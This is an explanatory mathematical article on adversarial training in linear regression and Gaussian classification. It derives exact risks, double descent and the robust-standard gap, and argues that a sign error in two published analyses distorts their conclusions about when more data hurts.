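# Exact high-dimensional analysis of adversarial training, and when more data hurts

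## What is adversarial training, and which errors can more data change?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little damage to its predictions. For example, an attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a number that measures how wrong a prediction is) over the training examples, whereas adversarial training replaces each example with the version that has the highest loss within a fixed distance and minimises the average over those.

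Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary training does. In a few simple models, mostly linear ones, theorists can compute the test error exactly. Some of their calculations show that more training data can widen this accuracy gap, contrary to the usual expectation. Others concern a different error, which more data can raise over some range of sample sizes.

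Write the training set as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of p numbers and yᵢ is the label or response. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. Adversarial training then solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The adversary may add any Δᵢ of size at most ε to the input, and the label stays the same. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of Δᵢ. Under the ℓ∞ norm the adversary may move every coordinate by up to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. The two differ greatly in high dimension. With p = 1000 coordinates, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a change of Euclidean length up to about 3.2.

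*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max problem the standard description of adversarial training. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For a neural network the inner problem is not concave, so nobody can guarantee finding its maximum. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will seldom find much worse perturbations, though isolated ones could still exist. For a linear model, the inner maximum can be found exactly.

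### The inner maximum in a linear model

A linear model predicts ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of θ. A perturbation Δ shifts this prediction by ⟨Δ, θ⟩, so the adversary's choice of a p-dimensional vector affects the prediction only through this one number. When ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest possible shift is ε‖θ‖\*, where the dual norm ‖θ‖\* is the largest value of ⟨u, θ⟩ over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values.

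With squared loss, the adversary shifts the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The worst-case loss on one example is therefore

(|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖\*)².

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves the lemma by using Hölder's inequality to bound the error under any allowed perturbation, then constructing a perturbation that attains the bound. Under an ℓ2 budget, that perturbation has length ε and points along θ or directly against it, depending on the sign of the error. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it changes every coordinate by ε, with signs that either all match those of θ or are all reversed.

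Classification works the same way. With labels y = ±1, the margin y⟨x, θ⟩ is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows. The adversary lowers the margin as far as the budget allows, so a loss ℓ(y⟨x, θ⟩) becomes ℓ(y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖\*). *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved both formulas for any norm and a wide class of convex losses.

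Take θ = (3, −4), whose ℓ2 norm is 5 and whose ℓ1 norm is 7, and let ε = 0.1. If the model's prediction is off by 1, the squared loss is 1. The ℓ2 adversary raises the loss to 1.5² = 2.25, and the ℓ∞ adversary raises it to 1.7² = 2.89. In classification, the same adversaries would cut a margin of 1 to 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

If we expand the square and average over the examples, the objective becomes the ordinary mean squared error, plus ε²‖θ‖\*², plus 2ε‖θ‖\* times the mean absolute error. Adversarial training therefore penalises large parameters, much as ridge regression does by adding λ‖θ‖² to the squared error. But the last term also scales with the model's mean absolute error, so it vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly.

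When n < p, a linear model can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for every budget up to a positive threshold that depends on the dataset, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. For an ℓ2 budget below the threshold, adversarial training therefore gives the same model as ordinary least squares when one picks the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Ridge regression reaches this fit only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

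### Three errors

The claim that "more data hurts" may refer to the standard risk, which is the expected loss on fresh, unperturbed data, or to the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss on fresh data that the adversary has perturbed within the budget. It may also refer to the robust-standard gap, which is the standard risk of an adversarially trained model minus that of a model trained ordinarily on the same data.

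Linear regression with Gaussian inputs lets one write the first two down exactly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, took inputs with p independent standard normal coordinates and responses y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + noise, where θ₀ is the true parameter vector. They measured everything per dimension: the noise has variance pσ², the squared length of θ₀ is pV², and they divided both risks by p. For any fitted vector θ̂, with an ℓ2 adversary,

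standard risk = σ² + ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p,

adversarial risk = standard risk + ε²‖θ̂‖²/p + 2√(2/π) · ε · (‖θ̂‖/√p) · √(standard risk).

The second formula is the closed form above, averaged over test points. The factor √(2/π) is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. The standard risk depends only on the distance from θ̂ to the true parameter, but the adversarial risk also depends on the length of θ̂, so moving θ̂ closer to the true parameter can increase the adversarial risk.

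Set σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5. A model that always predicts zero has standard risk 2 and adversarial risk 2, since the adversary cannot change its output. The true vector θ₀ has standard risk 1, the lowest possible, and adversarial risk 2.05. Shrinking θ₀ to about 0.52 of its length gives the lowest adversarial risk, 1.76, with standard risk 1.23. If more data moves a learner from the zero vector to θ₀, its standard risk halves, but its adversarial risk ends slightly higher than it started.

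The gap is the difference in standard risk between the adversarially trained model and the ordinary one. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) defined it as an average over training sets and proved that it can grow with n for a mixture of two Gaussian classes. The gap can grow even when both models improve. If extra data take the ordinary model's risk from 2.0 to 1.2 and the adversarially trained model's risk from 2.1 to 1.5, the gap triples from 0.1 to 0.3. The gap can also be negative. In their regression model, Javanmard and colleagues found that moderate adversarial training lowers the standard risk when n is smaller than p and raises it when n is many times p. The gap therefore goes from negative to positive with enough data, which can happen simply because the ordinary model improves faster.

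### The proportional limit

Much of learning theory proves upper bounds, for instance that an error is at most C·p/n for some constant C. A practitioner can use such a bound to estimate roughly how much data will suffice. It is little help in deciding whether more data hurts, because the error can rise over part of the range while staying below a bound that falls with n. Proving a rise from bounds alone would require a lower bound at the larger sample size that exceeds an upper bound at the smaller one, and this comparison is impossible when C is unknown. The gap is even harder to analyze this way, because it is a difference between two errors of similar size.

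Exact analyses therefore use the proportional limit, in which n and p grow together while the sampling ratio δ = n/p, the number of examples per input dimension, stays fixed. This keeps n and p comparable, whereas the classical limit fixes p and sends n to infinity, which removes that region and takes the error of least squares to the noise level. In the proportional limit, the randomness of the training set averages out, and the risk converges to a definite number that depends on δ, σ, V and ε. For least squares, random-matrix theory gives this number. For adversarial training, Javanmard and colleagues derived it using the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) also applies to classification.

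Each value of δ describes a limit in which n and p grow together, whereas someone who collects more data keeps p fixed and increases n. Reading the limiting curve from left to right as the effect of more data is therefore an approximation. Javanmard and colleagues found a close match between theory and simulation at p = 1000, so the approximation is good even at ordinary sizes. For plain least squares, *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) also derives how the risk fluctuates in finite samples. Under certain assumptions, the resulting confidence intervals at two sample sizes confirm that the larger sample does worse.

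### Double descent without an adversary

Least squares chooses the θ̂ that minimises the squared error on the training data; when several vectors fit the data exactly, the convention here is to take the shortest, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, computed its risk in the proportional limit for inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, Gaussian or not. With the noise in the test response included, and per dimension as before, the standard risk is

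σ²(1 + 1/(δ − 1)) for δ > 1,

σ² + V²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ) for δ < 1.

When δ < 1, there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the middle term is bias. The shortest fit lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, so it misses the part of θ₀ outside that space. On average, that part accounts for a fraction 1 − δ of θ₀'s squared length, so more data steadily reduces the bias. The last term is variance, the error from fitting noise, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 1 from either side.

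Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explained the growth by considering the effect of adding one example. The new example's squared length is about p, but only about p − n of that lies outside the span of the earlier examples. The model must fit the new response exactly, including its noise, and it can keep its earlier fits only by changing θ̂ along the component outside that span. The change must be larger when this component is smaller. At n = p, or δ = 1, which is the interpolation threshold of least squares, exactly one vector fits the data, and it is typically very large. Once n exceeds p, an exact fit is no longer possible, the noise in different examples starts to cancel, and the risk falls towards σ².

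The risk falls before it rises only if the signal is strong enough. Differentiating the formula for δ < 1 puts the minimum at δ = 1 − σ/V, which is positive only if V exceeds σ. Nakkiran simulated a case with strong signal, p = 1000 and V = 10σ. In units where predicting zero has an excess risk (the risk above the noise level) of 1, the formulas give 0.19 at n = 900, about 1 at n = 990, a peak at n = 1000, and 0.1 at n = 1100. Going from 900 examples to 990 therefore multiplies the excess risk by about five. This pattern, in which the error falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate, is called sample-wise double descent. When σ = V, the risk rises from the first examples until δ = 1.

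The table below gives values for σ = V = 1. It includes the adversarial risk at ε = 0.5, which follows from the formulas of Javanmard and colleagues and the length of θ̂, which Hastie and colleagues also computed. The last two columns are for ridge regression with the best penalty. None of the models were adversarially trained.

| Examples per dimension, δ | Least squares: standard risk | Least squares: adversarial risk | Tuned ridge: standard risk | Tuned ridge: adversarial risk |
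|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 1.88 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 1.78 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 10.10 | 20.55 | 1.65 | 2.34 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.62 | 2.34 |
| 1.1 | 11.00 | 22.53 | 1.59 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 6.14 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.56 | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.10 | 2.12 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

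At this noise level, least squares needs two examples per dimension to match a model that ignores its input. More data hurts all the way up to δ = 1, even without an adversary. A peak near the interpolation threshold in an adversarially trained model is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to adversarial training. When n < p and the ℓ2 budget is below the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues identified, adversarial training and least squares produce the same model, so their standard risks rise together and the robust-standard gap is exactly zero.

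### Tuned ridge regression removes the peak

The peak occurs because the model can fit noise no matter how long θ̂ becomes, and a penalty on length prevents that. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with independent standard Gaussian inputs and the best choice of λ, one more example never raises the expected standard risk, for every finite n and p. In the units used here, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/V², which does not depend on n. With this λ, the expected risk is a sum of terms that each depend on one singular value of the data matrix (a measure of how far the data spread in one direction). Each term falls as its singular value grows, and adding a row to the matrix cannot shrink any singular value. The expected risk also never rises with n when the penalty is larger than the best one, but there is no such guarantee when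 it is smaller.

In practice, σ and V are unknown. Hastie and colleagues showed that leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the λ that gives the best predictions of each training example from the others, does as well as the ideal choice in the proportional limit.

The guarantee does not extend to all data distributions, since Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a non-Gaussian one, with noise that varies with the input, on which even the best-tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. For Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates, they conjectured that tuning the ordinary ridge penalty is enough to prevent this, but they proved that error does not rise with more data only for a penalty adapted to the correlations.

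The theorem also covers only the standard risk. For the tuned penalty, the expected squared length of θ̂ and its expected squared distance from θ₀ add up to the squared length of θ₀. This identity gives the last column of the table. With more data, the estimate moves closer to θ₀, which lowers the adversarial risk, but it also grows longer, which raises that risk. At ε = 0.5, the adversarial risk rises from 2.00 with no data to about 2.34 near δ = 1 and then falls to 2.05, while the standard risk falls at every step.

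## When does more data widen the gap between robust and standard models?

Chen and colleagues prove that more data can widen the gap between robust and standard models in a classification problem simple enough to solve by hand. The problem has two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. In the class with label y, the j-th input coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean yμⱼ, where μⱼ ≥ 0, and standard deviation σⱼ, independently of the other coordinates. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the label of an input x from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

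The loss on an example is −y⟨w, x⟩, the negative margin. Most classification losses flatten out once the margin is large, but this linear loss keeps falling at the same rate as the margin grows, so training would push the weights to infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore restricted every weight to between −W and W. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

How the gap behaves depends mainly on the relative strength r = ε/μ, the adversary's budget divided by the class mean in one coordinate. The two class centres lie 2μ apart in that coordinate. At r = 1 the adversary can move both centres to the midpoint, so the coordinate no longer distinguishes them, and above 1 it can push each centre past the midpoint.

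One might expect the gap never to be negative, to close gradually as data accumulate, and to vanish with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues confirmed the first expectation for this problem and showed that the other two can fail. Suppose every coordinate has the same μ and σ, and r is below 1. Their Theorem 1 then guarantees that each additional example widens the gap as long as

n < max{3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − r))} · (σ/μ)²,

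and that each additional example narrows it once

n ≥ (K₀ + 2 log(1/(1 − r))) · (σ/μ)².

The logarithm is natural, and K₀ is a constant that depends on neither the data nor the adversary. The theorem gives no value for K₀ and does not cover the range between the two thresholds, but the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If r is above 1, the gap grows with every additional example and approaches a positive limit.

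When the coordinates differ, the theorem guarantees a growing gap only up to the smallest of the coordinates' first thresholds, and a shrinking gap only from the largest of their second thresholds. The number of dimensions p appears in neither bound. Each weight has its own limits, so the problem splits into p separate one-dimensional problems. The relevant quantity is therefore n(μ/σ)², rather than the sampling ratio n/p that governs least squares.

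### Solving for the trained classifier

Both trained models have short formulas, which a reader can check in a few lines. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. Multiplying by the label turns the examples of the second class around, so u estimates the class mean μ in each coordinate. Since an ℓ∞ adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, the average worst-case margin is ⟨u, w⟩ − ε‖w‖₁, a sum with one term per coordinate. In a single coordinate, adversarial training maximises

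u·w − ε|w| subject to −W ≤ w ≤ W.

With ε = 0, the best choice is the standard model, w = W·sign(u). With a positive budget ε, a weight with the same sign as u contributes (|u| − ε)|w|, and a weight with the opposite sign contributes −(|u| + ε)|w|. If the magnitude of the estimated mean, |u|, exceeds ε, the best choice is still W·sign(u), so adversarial training keeps the coordinate at full weight. If |u| is smaller than ε, every non-zero weight makes the objective negative, so the best choice is w = 0 and adversarial training discards the coordinate.

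The two models differ only in the coordinates where |u| < ε. There the standard model has a weight of W or −W and the robust model has none. Discarding the coordinate costs Wμ in expected test margin if u had the correct, positive sign, and saves Wμ if u had the wrong one. One coordinate therefore contributes to the gap

Wμ · [P(0 < u < ε) − P(−ε < u < 0)].

This expression cannot be negative, because a normal variable with a positive mean is more likely to fall between 0 and ε than between −ε and 0. Since u has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n, the contribution equals

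Wμ · [2Φ(a) − Φ((1 + r)a) − Φ((1 − r)a)], with a = μ√n/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Differentiating this formula also settles the region that Theorem 1 leaves open. The slope in a has the same sign as

2 − (1 + r)·exp(−r(2 + r)a²/2) − (1 − r)·exp(r(2 − r)a²/2).

For r below 1, this quantity is zero at a = 0, becomes positive, then crosses zero once and stays negative, so the gap in one coordinate has exactly one peak. For r of 1 or more, the quantity is positive at every a > 0, so the gap keeps growing.

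With several unequal coordinates, the total gap is the sum of their contributions. For example, if ε = 0.7 and two coordinates have μ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the relative strength ε/μ is 0.7 in the first and 1.4 in the second. The first contribution rises and then falls back to zero, while the second keeps rising towards 0.5W, so the total gap never closes.

### A sign error in the published formula

The classifier derived above differs from the one in the original paper. Lemma 10 of Chen and colleagues gives the robust weight as

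W · sign(u − ε·sign(u)).

The two formulas agree when |u| is larger than ε. When |u| is smaller, subtracting ε·sign(u) from u reverses its sign, so the published formula gives a weight of full size W with the sign opposite to u. For example, with u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, the objective u·w − ε|w| is −0.4 at w = 1, zero at w = 0 and −1.4 at w = −1. The published formula gives w = −1, the worst weight in the permitted range.

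The published formula would be correct if the adversary first chose its perturbations against the standard model and the learner then trained on those fixed examples. The label-weighted mean of the examples would be u − ε·sign(u), and the learner would choose weights with the same sign. In adversarial training, however, the adversary responds to whatever weights the learner chooses, so if the learner reverses the sign of a weight, the adversary reverses the corresponding perturbation.

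The error makes the published gap exactly twice the true gap, whatever the distribution of the data. In every coordinate and for every training set, the published weight equals twice the correct robust weight minus the standard weight. If |u| > ε, all three weights are the same. If |u| < ε, the correct robust weight is zero and the published weight is the negative of the standard weight. Doubling the gap doesn't change the ranges of n over which it grows or shrinks, so the thresholds in Theorem 1 still hold.

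In each coordinate, the limiting gap in Theorem 1 is twice the correct value. It should be Wμ rather than 2Wμ for r above 1, and Wμ/2 rather than Wμ for r = 1. For r above 1, a gap of 2Wμ would require the robust model, given unlimited data, to put full weight on every coordinate in the wrong direction. The correct robust model puts no weight on any coordinate, so it ignores its input.

The doubling applies to the difference between the two models, so we can't assume the same for the test loss of the robust model alone. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies that loss in the same setting.

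A later analysis shows where the error matters. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, adopted the published classifier as the "exact form" and used it to study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. A model whose loss is much lower on its training data than on fresh data makes this easier, so Hayes computed the difference between test loss and training loss in the same Gaussian problem. For ε above 2μ, Hayes concluded that this difference becomes negative once n is large enough. With the correct classifier, it is

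(Wσ/√(2πn)) · [exp(−n(μ − ε)²/(2σ²)) + exp(−n(μ + ε)²/(2σ²))]

per coordinate, which is positive for every n and every budget. The negative difference comes from the sign error. Hayes's comparisons between the robust and standard models survive, because here too the error only doubles the distance between them.

Hayes also trained linear classifiers on this problem by gradient descent, with 100 coordinates and μ = σ = 1, and reported that the average loss differences closely matched the formula. But the test errors from the same experiment contradict the reversed signs. At ε = 2μ and n = 3, the published formula would give about 92% of the weights the wrong sign, so the classifier would mislabel almost every test point. Hayes instead found that test error fell to zero once n exceeded 2, including at this budget. Gradient descent on the true objective would explain this result. When |u| <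 ε, it moves a weight towards zero from either side, and faster from the wrong side. The weight then fluctuates around zero, mostly on the correct side, and 100 such weights together classify correctly.

### How the gap rises and falls

To illustrate the weak-adversary case, Chen and colleagues plotted the gap for a single coordinate with μ = W = 1 and σ = 2. The table below gives the values from the correct formula at ε = 0.9, just below the class mean. The test loss is the standard risk under the linear loss, so lower is better, and the minimum is −1.

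| Training examples, n | Standard model: test loss | Robust model: test loss | Gap | Gap from the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 25 | −0.99 | −0.60 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1600 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Both models improve at every step in the table, and with unlimited data both reach w = 1. The gap rises and then falls because the standard model gets there with fewer examples. It has the right weight whenever u is positive, so the sampling error σ/√n only has to be small compared with μ. The robust model needs u to exceed ε, so the sampling error has to be small compared with μ − ε, which is a tenth of μ here and therefore takes 100 times as many examples. At n = 100, the robust model has the correct weight with probability 0.69,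 which the standard model already reaches at n = 1.

With very little data the gap is small, because discarding coordinates sometimes helps. At n = 1, the robust model discards a weight with the correct sign in 17% of training sets and one with the wrong sign in 14%, so the gain nearly offsets the loss. At n = 25, it discards a correct weight in 40% of training sets and a wrong one in fewer than 1%. After that, the standard model can barely improve, so the gap shrinks about as fast as the robust model improves.

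The peak shifts with the relative strength. The next table keeps σ = 2μ and compares the guarantee in Theorem 1 with the peak of the exact formula.

| Relative strength, r | Theorem 1 guarantees growth while n is below | The gap peaks near n = | Gap at the peak, in units of Wμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 24 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 42 | 0.49 |
| above 1 | every n | no peak | rises to 1.00 |

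All these sample sizes scale with (σ/μ)², so with σ = 20μ they would be 100 times as large. Chen and colleagues stressed that the period of growth can be arbitrarily long, and that nobody can predict its end without knowing the data distribution and the strength of the adversary. As r approaches 1, the period of growth lengthens only logarithmically, while the recovery lengthens in proportion to 1/(1 − r)². At r = 0.9 the gap is back down to 0.16 by n = 400, but at r = 0.99 the same recovery takes 40,000 examples. With a few thousand examples at r = 0.99, the gap would be shrinking but still close to its maximum.

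### What a gap in linear loss means for accuracy

In one dimension, the error rate rises and falls with the linear loss. The classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of its weight. If a coin toss decides the prediction when the weight is zero, the expected error rate depends on the average weight in the same way as the linear loss. In the worked example, the gap of 0.39 at n = 25 corresponds to a difference of 7.4 percentage points in test error.

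When r is below 1 and there are many coordinates, a large gap in linear loss need not mean a large loss of accuracy. Suppose there are 100 coordinates like the one in the example. At n = 25 the gap is 100 times as large, about 39, because the robust model has discarded about 40 useful coordinates. But with the remaining 60 or so, it still mislabels fewer than one test point in 10,000. The standard model mislabels fewer than one in a million, and an ordinary test set would not reveal the difference.

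The two models can also be compared under attack. In one coordinate, attacking a weight w adds ε|w| to the expected loss. A discarded coordinate adds nothing, which helps the robust model when data are scarce. In the worked example at n = 4, the adversarial risk is about 0.00 for the robust model and 0.22 for the standard one. From n = 17 onwards, however, the standard model does better under attack as well, and at n = 25 its adversarial risk is −0.09, compared with −0.06 for the robust model. Both models' weights approach the same value as n grows, and the standard model's weight is closer to it. In this problem, adversarial training therefore has no lasting benefit against an adversary with r below 1, even if only robustness matters.

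When r is above 1, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. The standard model then has a positive adversarial risk of W(ε − μ) per coordinate, while the robust model has an adversarial risk of zero because it ignores its input. It is doubtful whether robustness to such attacks is desirable, because they can move a typical member of one class to where the other class is more likely. Hayes acknowledged that an ideal classifier should label some of the perturbed examples differently.

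### Binary inputs

The gap has a similar overall shape when each input coordinate takes only two values. In the Bernoulli model of Chen and colleagues, the j-th coordinate equals yθⱼ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθⱼ otherwise. The signal strength τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the coordinate would carry no information about the label, and at τ = 1 it would determine the label. The class mean in coordinate j is τθⱼ, so the relative strength is ε/(τθⱼ). A smaller τ therefore makes the coordinate noisier and easier to attack, even though its two values stay the same distance apart.

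Here the gap zigzags as n grows, because the average u can take only n + 1 values. Let W = θ = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and give any coordinate with u = 0 a weight of zero in both models. At n = 7 the averages closest to zero are ±1/7, which are within the budget, and the correct formula gives a gap of 0.058. At n = 8 the only possible average within the budget is 0, since the next closest are ±0.25, so the two models coincide and the gap is zero. At n = 9 the gap rises to 0.039. We can therefore learn little about whether more data helps by comparing the gap at two neighbouring sample sizes. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by proving that the gap stays within a strip around a smoother curve, and that the strip's centre follows the trends of the Gaussian case.

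By the law of large numbers, u converges to τθ as the amount of data grows. The true gap in one coordinate therefore tends to zero if ε is below τθ and to Wτθ if ε is above it. The published limit for a strong adversary is again twice the true limit, because the doubling does not depend on the distribution.

### Regression with a single input

Chen and colleagues also simulated linear regression with one input, drawn from either a Gaussian or a Poisson distribution, and again found that the adversary's strength determines whether the gap eventually shrinks. In this setting the gap can be negative, and with Gaussian inputs and a single training example it is minus infinity.

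To see why, let y = θ₀x + noise, with Gaussian noise, and fit a single weight θ to one training point. Least squares fits the point perfectly, so its estimate is y/x and its error is the noise divided by x. This error is very large when x is close to zero, and its expected square is infinite. Adversarial training minimises (|y − θx| + ε|θ|)². The solution is still y/x if |x| exceeds ε, but it is zero if |x| is smaller than ε. This is the same rule as in classification, with x in place of the average u. It avoids the very large errors that least squares makes when x is close to zero.

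The robust model's expected risk is finite for every n. Its training objective is at least ε²θ² at any weight θ and equals the average of yᵢ² at a weight of zero. The square of the trained weight is therefore at most the average of yᵢ² divided by ε², which has a finite mean. Least squares has infinite expected risk at n = 2, as it does at n = 1, because the mean of 1/(x₁² + x₂²) is infinite. The gap is thus minus infinity at both sample sizes and becomes finite at n = 3. A simulated average at n = 1 or 2 does not converge, however many runs are added, because a few extreme runs dominate it. Poisson inputs avoid the problem because they are whole numbers, so a non-zero input is never smaller than 1.

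With one input dimension, n = 1 is also the interpolation threshold of least squares. Part of the growth in the gap after that point therefore occurs because the standard model is recovering from its own peak in test error, which it would do whatever the adversary's budget.

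## Can more data raise the standard test error itself?

A growing gap does not show that more data harms the robust model, since the gap can grow while both models improve. Min and colleagues made the stronger claim that more data can raise the standard risk of the adversarially trained model itself. They studied the same problem, with two Gaussian classes, the linear loss, weights between −W and W, and an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that there are two constants c₁ < c₂, both between 0 and 1, that separate three regimes:

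- Against a weak adversary, with a budget below c₁ times the smallest class mean in any coordinate, every additional example lowers the standard risk.
- Against a medium adversary, with a budget above c₂ times the largest class mean but below the smallest, the standard risk falls, rises over an intermediate range of sample sizes, and then falls again. This part assumes that μⱼ/σⱼ is the same in every coordinate.
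- Against a strong adversary, with a budget at or above the largest class mean, every additional example raises the standard risk once n is large enough.

The theorem does not specify the constants. A corollary shows that when all coordinates are identical, the rising stage of the medium regime becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ from below.

Min and colleagues explained the regimes by two opposing effects of data. A larger training set represents the population better, which helps, but it also gives the adversary more examples to corrupt, which hurts. They suggested that with a medium budget, the harm outweighs the benefit for a while. But the harmful effect does not seem to grow with n. The adversary can move each example by at most ε, so it can move their average by at most ε, however many there are. More data leaves that shift unchanged and reduces only the sampling error.

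They included the strong regime mainly for completeness, remarking that perturbations in practice do not usually exceed the signal. The practical relevance of their claim therefore depends mostly on the medium regime.

### Checking the medium regime

In the version of the paper with full proofs, Min and colleagues start from the robust weight W · sign(u − ε·sign(u)), where u is the label-weighted average of the training inputs. This is the formula with the sign error. The correct weight in each coordinate is W·sign(u) if |u| exceeds ε, and zero otherwise. The coordinate's expected contribution to the standard risk is therefore

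−Wμ · [P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε)].

Since u is normal, this equals

Wμ · [1 − Φ((1 + r)a) − Φ((1 − r)a)], with a = μ√n/σ.

When r is below 1, both 1 + r and 1 − r are positive, so both values of Φ grow with n and the risk falls with every additional example. The medium part of Theorem 1 is therefore false for a learner that actually minimises the adversarial training objective. The steady improvement that the theorem guarantees for weak adversaries holds for every budget below the smallest class mean.

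The sign error doubles the gap between robust and standard loss, so the published loss is the correct robust loss plus the correct gap. The published curve therefore rises when the gap grows faster than the robust loss falls. In a numerical evaluation of the published formula, this happens for r between about 0.70 and 1.

The next table compares the two versions for a single coordinate with μ = W = 1 and σ = 2, the setting Min and colleagues plotted. All entries are standard risks under the linear loss, so lower is better.

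| Training examples, n | ε = 0.9, published | ε = 0.9, exact | ε = 1.5, published | ε = 1.5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| 20 | −0.20 | −0.59 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| unlimited | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At ε = 0.9, the published loss reaches an early low at n = 2, peaks near n = 19, and does not return to that low until n = 86. The exact loss, which comes from a learner that solves the training problem, falls throughout. The double descent curves that Min and colleagues showed for this setting can therefore only have come from the published weight.

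They also pointed to experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which other researchers had seen similar behaviour at ordinary budgets. The medium regime of this theorem cannot explain the behaviour in those experiments.

### Why the risk still rises against a strong adversary

When r is above 1, the standard risk really does rise. It first falls, reaches its lowest point near

n = (σ/μ)² · log((r + 1)/(r − 1)) / (2r),

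and then climbs back to zero. For ε = 1.5 in the table, this formula gives n = 2.1. The published formula has the loss climbing to +Wμ instead, because it reverses the weight where the correct model sets it to zero. With a coin toss again deciding the prediction at zero weight, the expected error rate in this example goes from 44% at n = 2 to 50% with unlimited data. The best possible error rate is 31%.

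Theorem 1 also includes the boundary case in the strong regime. But when the coordinates are identical and ε = μ, the exact risk falls with every added example, towards −Wμ/2 per coordinate.

When ε is larger than μ, adversarial training keeps a coordinate only if sampling error pushes |u| above ε, and when this happens u has the correct sign more often than not. A model trained on few examples therefore does better than chance on unperturbed data, but only because sampling error keeps it away from the population robust minimiser, the model that adversarial training would return with unlimited data. More data brings the trained model closer to this minimiser, whose weights are all zero here and whose standard risk is higher than that of the noisier models trained on less data.

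The adversarial risk moves the other way. Attacking a weight w adds ε|w| to the loss, so the robust model's expected adversarial risk in one coordinate is

W · [(ε − μ)·P(u > ε) + (ε + μ)·P(u < −ε)].

When ε is above μ, both terms are positive and both probabilities shrink as n grows, so every additional example lowers the adversarial risk. At ε = 1.5, it falls from 0.28 at n = 2 to 0.07 at n = 20, while the standard risk rises from −0.32 to −0.13. When ε is below μ, the first term is negative and its probability grows, so the adversarial risk also falls with every example. More data therefore always lowers the risk that training minimises. At large budgets it raises the standard risk because that risk is measured without the attack that training assumes.

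### Double descent when coordinates differ

Theorem 1 does not cover budgets that exceed the class mean in some coordinates but not in others. For these budgets, genuine double descent is possible even with the correct weights.

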